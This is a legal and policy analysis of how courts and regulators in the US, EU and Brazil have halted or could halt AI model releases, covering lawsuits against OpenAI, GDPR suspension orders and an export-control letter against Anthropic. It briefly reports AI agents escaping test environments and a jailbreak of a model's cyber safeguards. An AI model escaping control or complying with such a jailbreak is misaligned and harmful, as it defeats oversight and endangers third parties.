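On 28 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval while his lawsuit continues. The request goes further than stopping one release. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reported that he had sued in June after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University.

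If Florida's attorney general won, OpenAI would need prior approval for new models, even though the consumer law he is using contains no such requirement. He argues that because this law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, expressly allows injunctions, the state only has to show that it is likely to win and does not have to prove irreparable harm (WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026)). The motion also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the UN Security Council five days earlier that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control.

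The quotation makes the request more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether training a model deceives or unfairly injures anyone in Florida. Much of the motion concerns children who use ChatGPT, and a judge could protect them by restricting ChatGPT. To stop all development, the state would have to connect unreleased models to a violation of the consumer statute. The escapes from test environments may help the state make that connection, because they injured outsiders before any release.

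Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that an injunction under the provision Florida cites is "effective throughout the state", and doubts that it would bind OpenAI elsewhere. If that is right, OpenAI could comply by training its models in other states, and the order would matter mainly as a precedent.

OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. The judge may therefore see little urgency, although OpenAI could end the pause at any time. Its spokesperson said it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the motion in late October without mentioning a decision, and none appears to have followed by early December.

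Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Among other things, they want the courts to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values (Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). A judge would have trouble enforcing such an order. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to write software, so the two sides would dispute whether a model was improving itself. There is also no accepted test for alignment with human values. An order not to release a specific model until a specific filter works would be far easier to obey and to check.

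The eight attorneys general belong to both parties, so the idea of stopping development through consumer law has some support in each. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reads these suits as a sign that attorneys general are newly willing to act quickly against AI developers.

California's case against OpenAI uses broken safety assurances more directly. According to the allegations summarised by CBS News, OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, even as its agents were escaping. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the Attorney General calling OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If a judge accepts that general assurances about testing can deceive the public, a case based on a specific promise in a published framework should be easier to make.

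Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to suspend further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). If these organisations rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, they will have to show that they lost money or property, which the Attorney General does not have to do.

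### Consumer law in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to allow a court or authority to prohibit an unfair practice that is imminent but has not started, without proof of loss or intent. Under the directive, a company also misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy.

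Lab B might fall under that rule if it advertised that it follows the Code of Practice for AI models and then released a model without a safeguard that the code clearly required. Many of the code's commitments let the developer choose the safeguards, so the official would have to find a commitment precise enough to verify. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a patient who used the chatbot at home would count as a consumer, but a hospital that bought the model because of the promised filter would not.

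In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case around the end of the year without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including in Italian. A warning is a good remedy for invented facts because it prompts users to check the chatbot's answers, but it would not protect someone exposed to a virus that another user had made with a model's help.

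## Data protection orders that suspended AI services

Since 2023, regulators in Italy, Ireland and Brazil have used data protection law to interrupt at least seven AI services, launches or uses of data for training. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy two days after first writing to the company. Italy's competition authority opened its consumer case against DeepSeek a few months later.

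### The power to ban processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. This usually includes collecting web pages to train a model and answering a user's question. Processing is lawful only on one of six grounds, such as the person's consent or the company's legitimate interests, and the company has to show which ground it relies on. If it can't, it is breaking the law. By contrast, releasing a frontier model is lawful unless an official can show an infringement.

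Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban data processing, temporarily or permanently, without going to court. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a ban on processing Italian users' data effectively switches the service off in Italy. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which for Lab B would be up to $2.4 billion.

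An authority can also become involved before processing starts. A company must assess high-risk processing beforehand and consult the authority if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority then has eight weeks to advise, or 14 in complex cases, and may use its Article 58 powers, including the ban. But the company makes the assessment itself, so it can avoid the consultation by concluding that it has reduced the risk enough.

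The data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads any cross-border case against it. For many American technology firms, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. In an emergency, Article 66 lets another country's authority act at once, but only on its own territory and for up to three months. For a longer or wider measure, it has to ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent decision. Norway did this in 2023, when it banned Meta's behavioural advertising for three months and the Board then had the ban extended across the European Economic Area.

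| Case | What stopped | Legal route | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, February 2023 | The service in Italy | Urgent order under Article 58 | More than five months |
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | The service in Italy | Urgent order under Article 58 | Four weeks |
| Google Bard, EU, June 2023 | The launch | Objection by the Irish regulator, no order | One month |
| Meta, EU, June 2024 | Training on public posts, and the launch of Meta AI | Request by the Irish regulator, no order | Eleven months for training, nine for the launch |
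| Meta, Brazil, July 2024 | Training on Brazilian users' data | Preventive measure | Two months |
| X, Ireland, August 2024 | Use of Europeans' posts to train Grok | Application to the High Court | Permanently, for the posts concerned |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Processing of data of people in Italy | Urgent order under Article 58 | Still in force in March 2026 |

### Italy's orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

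Replika is a chatbot that plays a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists who tested it reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable answers. The Garante's formal decision, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relies on those reports, app store reviews, the company's privacy policy, and its sign-up form, which asked for a name, email address and gender but not an age.

The Garante's president signed the order alone. An internal rule allows this when a case is too urgent to convene the four-member board, but such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The order took effect as soon as Replika's American developer, Luka, received it, and Luka blocked access from Italy.

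In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka improved its privacy policy and age checks. Almost two years later, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that children turned away by Replika could still get round the checks by trying again in a private browser window with another email address and date of birth. The Garante fined Luka €5 million, and Luka appealed. The Garante's press release *AI* (2025) announced the fine and a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

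The president used the same emergency procedure against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the concerns also included inaccurate answers about people and the lack of any age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users. Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list a message from the lawyer Carlo Blengino, who complained that the order contained no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. The criticism is fair, since ChatGPT had been available for four months. The board nevertheless ratified the order on 8 April.

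The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object to that use, and correct or delete false information about them at their request. It also had to ask users their age and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the conditions concerned what ChatGPT could do. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and added a form for opting out of training.

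DeepSeek's chatbot drew millions of downloads within days in January 2025, and an Italian consumer organisation complained about it. On 28 January the Garante sent the company questions about its data and gave it 20 days to answer, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. DeepSeek answered the next day that it did not operate in Italy, had withdrawn its app from the Italian stores, and was not subject to the GDPR.

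Because of that reply, the Garante acted before the 20 days were up. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) states that the GDPR applied because people in Italy could still use the website. The company had not answered the main questions, had no EU representative, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and published its privacy policy only in English. The Garante imposed a "definitive" limitation with immediate effect, even though it had only just opened its investigation.

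The Garante could act quickly in all three cases because most of the evidence was public. Its staff could find violations by reading a privacy policy and trying to open an account. They did not have to obtain a model's weights, appoint experts or predict how someone might use the model's answers.

### Launches and training postponed elsewhere

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. In the week of the planned launch, the Irish regulator said that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen Google's data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of processing personal data. Google postponed the launch until 13 July and gave users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report back to the regulator three months later.

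The regulator obtained this halt before launch, within days and without a formal order, because Google chose to wait. If the company had gone ahead, the regulator would have had to use its legal powers against a service that people were already using.

Meta paused for longer. In June 2024 it agreed, at the Irish regulator's request, to put off training AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, arguing that the product would be second-rate without European data. Meta released the assistant there in March 2025, using a model it had not trained on those posts. It resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

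Opponents tried twice to stop the training from resuming. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May after a brief review found no breach. Hamburg's data protection authority had begun an Article 66 procedure to keep Germans' data out of the training for three months, but it dropped the plan a few days later. By then Meta had spent almost a year answering the Irish regulator's objections, and no obvious violation remained.

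On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed the same kind of training. The policy had taken effect in Brazil on 26 June. The order was a preventive measure, which Brazilian administrative law permits without first hearing the company when there is an imminent risk. The ANPD considered that Meta had probably chosen the wrong legal ground, told users too little, made objecting too difficult and failed to protect children's data.

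Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed the order, far too little to deter it on its own. Meta complied anyway and also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil for a time. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude the accounts of under-18s.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court because the social network X was using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. Irish law lets the regulator ask the High Court to suspend or prohibit data processing when people's rights need urgent protection, and the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such a power over AI before. X agreed within days to stop using the posts, and Grok stayed available throughout. The case ended in September when X made its commitment permanent, so the court never decided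 how serious a breach must be to justify an order.

### The Court of Rome's ruling on OpenAI

After Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. Rome's court of first instance annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The court's reason was that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it still had jurisdiction over infringements completed before that date. The judge disagreed, relying on a European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists.

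OpenAI had not asked the court to annul the 2023 ban, so the ruling leaves open whether that ban was lawful. But under the ruling, the Garante could not ban ChatGPT now by treating OpenAI as a company with no establishment in the EU. It would have to use Article 66 for a measure lasting at most three months, show that the case substantially affected only people in Italy, or wait for Ireland to decline the case.

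*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the court took jurisdiction from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the Irish subsidiary existed. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately. By the court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened an EU office shortly before a fine, only the authority in that country would keep its power to act. The Italian ban might survive because the Garante adopted it before any such move, but DeepSeek could argue that an order issued at the start of an investigation was never final.

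As the Cross-Border Data Forum points out, the annulled fine was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over ChatGPT's launch. The temporary ban had achieved more, since OpenAI changed its service within weeks so it could operate in Italy again.

### A privacy order against Lab B

Suppose Lab B has its main EU establishment in Dublin, and its tester's warning about the broken biology filter reaches a data protection official on 13 September. She could ask the Irish High Court for an urgent order if she works for the Irish regulator, or use Article 66 of the GDPR if she works elsewhere in the EU. A week might be enough time to act, since Italy's Garante needed only two days for DeepSeek.

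She would first need to find a breach of data protection law. The broken filter does not breach it, because instructions for making a virus are not information about an identifiable person. She could object to the launch if she found that Lab B had never written an impact assessment for the new model, but Lab B could write one over the weekend and release the model on Monday without repairing the filter.

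A slower company might lose two weeks or more, which is all the time Lab B's engineers need, but the order would not require them to spend it on the filter. If the official's emails showed that she cared about viruses and had used the missing assessment as a pretext, Lab B could also ask a court to annul the order, because an EU authority may use a power only for the purpose for which the law granted it.

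Data protection law can be used against a dangerous AI capability when the danger involves someone's data. In its review of 2025, Garante (2026) describes an inquiry into deepfakes that began with complaints. In October 2025 it blocked Clothoff, an app that turned photographs of real people into fake nudes. The app could not do this without processing the victim's picture, so banning the processing stopped the harm. Replika is a milder example, because Luka restricted sexual conversations after the ban. A model that compiled dossiers for stalkers could be banned on the same grounds.

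A more drastic remedy would be to delete the model. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that an authority might order this if a company had trained the model unlawfully on personal data and deletion was proportionate. Deletion would remove the model's knowledge of viruses, but Lab B could take the personal data out of its training material and train another model on the same biology textbooks. Under the same opinion, if a company has made a model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, even if the original training was unlawful. No European authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model.

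A ban on the company's processing also would not recall copies of the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order, and Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud service the day before the order. An Italian company could keep running R1 on its own servers after the Garante blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, as long as it followed data protection law itself.

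## The US export-control order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models. Within hours, the models were offline worldwide, whereas Italy's order against DeepSeek applied only in Italy. The department relied on export controls, so it did not have to show that Anthropic had broken any law.

### Eighteen days in June

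Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and went to far fewer customers, according to National Law Review.

A researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon's chief executive told the government about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release. They turned to export controls only when this failed, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

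Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. The company now needed an individual licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models available.

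Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June, he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day, DW reported.

In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that Lutnick did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that materially advance what AI can do.

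### How dangerous the flaw was

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a more dramatic account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, who said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

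Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

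If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. But a demonstration on minor flaws doesn't show what a skilled attacker could do with the same method, so the government may have had reason to worry even if it knew less than it implied. Anthropic's broader objection is harder to answer. It suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that companies could hardly release new models if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

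Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the government does not appear to have published its evaluation. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

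### The "is informed" letter

A company can normally look up whether it needs an export licence, because BIS publishes a list of controlled items and rules about forbidden uses and customers. BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for certain exports. Once it has the letter, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know of the risk.

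Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letters often preceded public rules. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it covered all foreign nationals.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in an article on Mondaq. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for extending the rule to foreigners from every country. Commerce could justify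 the wider reach by arguing that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Canada.

The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as that section requires. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked which criteria Lutnick would use to lift the requirement. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licences do. That explains how Commerce acted so quickly, but it does not show that the government had properly identified the two models as an emerging technology.

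Ignoring the letter would have been dangerous because a wilful breach of the export rules is a crime, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. Lab B's managers might decide that a broken biology filter is worth a fine, but they would weigh the risk of prison differently.

### Whether using a model is an export

Sending a copy of the weights to a server in France would be an ordinary export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule probably covers an engineer from India who works with the weights in San Francisco.

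A customer, by contrast, types a question and gets an answer computed on Anthropic's servers, but never receives the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the word considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, which computers run but people can hardly read, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

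Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. But distillation takes a great deal of effort. So does reconstructing source code from object code, which the regulations do not treat as a release.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's server is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

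Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that the export is the model's answers. If a model writes instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, those instructions may be controlled technology no matter who receives them. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, even for harmless uses such as helping a Canadian with a cover letter.

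Commerce could have a stronger legal basis next time if it used the regulations' restrictions on services by Americans that support foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence. It could then require a licence for the service and avoid the argument about exports, but it would still need a connection to a foreign user involved in such work.

### Stopping a training run or a domestic release

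A letter like Lutnick's restricts a company only where there is an export. His letter also covered "in-country" transfers, which the regulations define as a change of user or use within a single foreign country, so the term does not include sales inside the United States. The table applies these rules to some actions a developer might take.

| Activity | Whether the letter could cover it |
|---|---|
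| Sending the weights to a data centre abroad | Yes |
| Letting a foreign engineer in California work with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answering a customer in France | Commerce assumed so in June, but lawyers doubt it |
| Answering an American customer in Ohio | No |
| Training a model in Texas with only American staff | No |
| Publishing the weights for anyone to download | Disputed, because the regulations exclude published technology and software |

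If a Commerce official heard about Lab B's broken biology filter on 13 September, she could have a letter sent that evening, a week before the release. She would not have to find an infringement, hold a hearing or wait for the model to go on sale. She could also cite a better provision than Lutnick did, because the export rules on biological weapons apply to users in every country.

Lab B might still launch on 20 September. It could sell the model without a licence to American businesses that it already knew would give access only to citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic had to switch its models off because it couldn't tell which of its customers were in those groups. A company that has paid to verify its customers would lose much less, but its customers could still include someone in Texas who wanted to make a virus.

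The letter could block some internal use and slow a training run, because Lab B would have to lock out its foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that this might exclude the people who could fix the problem. But Lab A's founder could finish his run and use the model as he liked if all his staff were American and his computers stayed in California.

### Review by the courts

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued the government in Washington. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a judge to annul the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and raised a free-speech objection.

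The strength of Legion's argument about exports may matter less than expected, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the review that people challenging a federal agency usually rely on. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, that review lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. A court can still hear constitutional claims and claims that Commerce did something the statute plainly forbids.

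The second kind of claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a US trade blacklist and failed to get a preliminary injunction. The federal appeals court in Washington required it to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear, mandatory prohibition in the statute. By that standard, Legion could persuade a judge that access is probably not an export and still lose. BIS's old advisory opinions would help only a little, because they are the agency's views and not prohibitions enacted by Congress.

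Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can also argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce might impose them again. No court appears to have ruled on the order's legality by early December.

The EU's urgent order and the American letter both have a doubtful legal basis. Lab B could challenge the EU order in a court that would examine that basis fully, but an American judge reviewing the letter would consider a much narrower question.

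### The executive order and the requests that followed

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to design a voluntary framework by the beginning of August. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed up to 90 days, but industry representatives complained that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

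Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But section 5(a) preserves all of agencies' existing powers, so Commerce could impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary framework has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days are too few to find a danger. Kessler addressed the first gap with a threat in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again when he eased the controls on Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US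 releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without needing such a letter. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Anthropic's partners, it released the model only to a small group of companies whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called it a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks. Semafor described the recipients as government-approved.

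A request like this can achieve more than the letter behind it, because a company can agree to delay a domestic release or even a training run, neither of which export law covers. If a Commerce official called Lab B on 13 September and asked for two weeks to test the biology filter, its managers would remember what happened to Anthropic and might well agree. But they could also refuse, as Anthropic did, and the official would then have only export controls, which are poorly suited to the danger.

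Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, the Associated Press reported. It adds to earlier promises by providing for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so officials can't use it to hold back a release, and it doesn't cover developers that haven't signed it, such as Lab A.

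### Power without published criteria

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but under a statute and through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Many of the critics hold a similar view. Cato Institute (2026) saw the lack of known facts as a rule-of-law problem and wanted Congress to pass a framework for AI. Several bills would now create one.

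Five Democratic senators warned in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) in August that businesses and allied governments may choose Chinese models if American ones can be taken offline without notice. They reported that the shares of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after Fable and Mythos went offline. That rise may have had other causes, but a hospital that had built its software on Fable would have had good reason to keep a second supplier.

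The senators also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally ask for changes to a model while mentioning a possible export control. These requests are probably the hardest part of the arrangement to supervise, because a company that gives in to a phone call has no written order to show a judge, and Congress may never hear about the call.

Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the controls ended within three weeks. But with a published threshold, Anthropic could have compared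 its treatment with OpenAI's.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects instead that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates of chips with serial numbers. The objection holds for weights that people have already downloaded, but it is less convincing for Fable, because every user depended on servers that Anthropic could cut off, and did cut off by midnight.

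### Export controls since October

The main change since then is a rule on chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent out more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. The rule could prevent a Chinese developer from training a frontier model on American chips in Malaysia, but it gives officials no power over a training run by Lab A or Lab B in the United States.

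According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule removed model weights from the list of controlled items, where the Biden administration had put them in January 2025. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce that control. BIS can still send letters about unlisted items, but the next developer to receive one could point out that the agency had just dropped its only general control on weights.

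No second letter to a model developer had become public by early December. That is weak evidence that none was sent, because the letters are confidential and a company that received one before a launch might announce a delay without giving the reason.

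## Defending an order to stop in court

The Commerce Department used a letter to take Anthropic's models offline without asking a judge, and American courts have very little power to review such letters. A state official has to persuade a judge before Lab B must stop anything. The European Commission can issue an order itself, and the company has to sue if it wants to challenge it.

Suppose California's Attorney General goes to a state court in San Francisco on Wednesday 15 September. He relies on the Unfair Competition Law and asks the judge to forbid the release until the biology filter works.

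### The test for a preliminary injunction

A full trial could take years, so he would ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. Federal courts follow the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The party seeking the injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

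The environmental groups in *Winter* wanted the Navy to limit its use of sonar during training because the noise might injure whales and dolphins. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that this standard was too lenient, and that the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh even a likely injury to the animals. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she thought a very strong legal case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

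Another part of the ruling would help Lab B. The groups' underlying complaint was that the Navy had not prepared an environmental study. The Court saw no basis for stopping the Navy's training on that ground, since a judge could order the Navy to write the study. If Lab B's only violation were a missing document, its lawyers would argue that a judge could likewise order the lab to write it without stopping the release. A broken promise to have a working filter is a better basis for an injunction, because publishing another document would not fix it.

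The Federal Trade Commission faces an easier test under the text of Section 13(b), which requires the judge to weigh the equities and the agency's chance of winning but does not mention irreparable harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held the National Labor Relations Board to the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction, which includes irreparable harm. A developer could argue that the FTC must meet that test too, though the wording of Section 13(b) weakens that argument.

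Public bodies can get injunctions more easily in California. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sued the operator of a hazardous waste site. The operator's permit covered geothermal and pesticide waste, but about two-thirds of the waste it took in over two months was of other kinds. The Supreme Court of California held that if a law specifically provides for injunctions and the public body will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can then try to show that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. If it succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms to both sides.

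A two-week delay would cost Lab B $224 million, but that might not count as grave harm. The waste company also faced a substantial loss, and the court noted that it could still process the waste its permit allowed. Lab B could likewise still sell its older models. A later ruling on the California Courts website quotes *People v. Uber* (2020) for the principle that nobody suffers grave harm by being prohibited from violating the law.

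Lab B's best answer is that SB 53 does not provide for injunctions. The Unfair Competition Law does, so the presumption may still apply, but Lab B would argue that the legislature never judged violating a safety framework serious enough to justify an injunction. If the judge agreed, the Attorney General would have to win an ordinary comparison of harms. He could include the public's loss of information as a harm. A California court did this in an environmental case described by the law firm Perkins Coie, but it declined to hold that withholding information always justifies an injunction.

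### Evidence of a harm that has not happened

A judge can act before harm occurs. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), several states sought an injunction to close shipping locks near Chicago before invasive carp could reach Lake Michigan. The federal appeals court accepted a "non-trivial" chance of an invasion as enough evidence of harm at that stage because an invasion would be irreversible. It still refused the injunction because government agencies were already working hard to keep the carp out.

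Both parts of that ruling matter for Lab B. The Attorney General could argue that a small chance of an irreversible epidemic deserves at least as much weight as a small chance of a carp invasion. Lab B could answer that its engineers are already repairing the filter, but its insistence on releasing the model before they finish would weaken that argument.

The most useful evidence would be specific to the model, such as test results showing that it produced working instructions for a virus, together with expert testimony that older models and textbooks did not give the same help. Lab B's own risk assessment would be even better, because the company could hardly call it speculation. An estimate that puts the chance of an outbreak at one in 500 would still be a problem under *Winter*, but less of one in California if the presumption applies.

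Florida's motion against OpenAI relies more on general warnings. According to Tom's Hardware, the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, WLRN reported. The state calls this a rare injunction that the defendants have publicly endorsed, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

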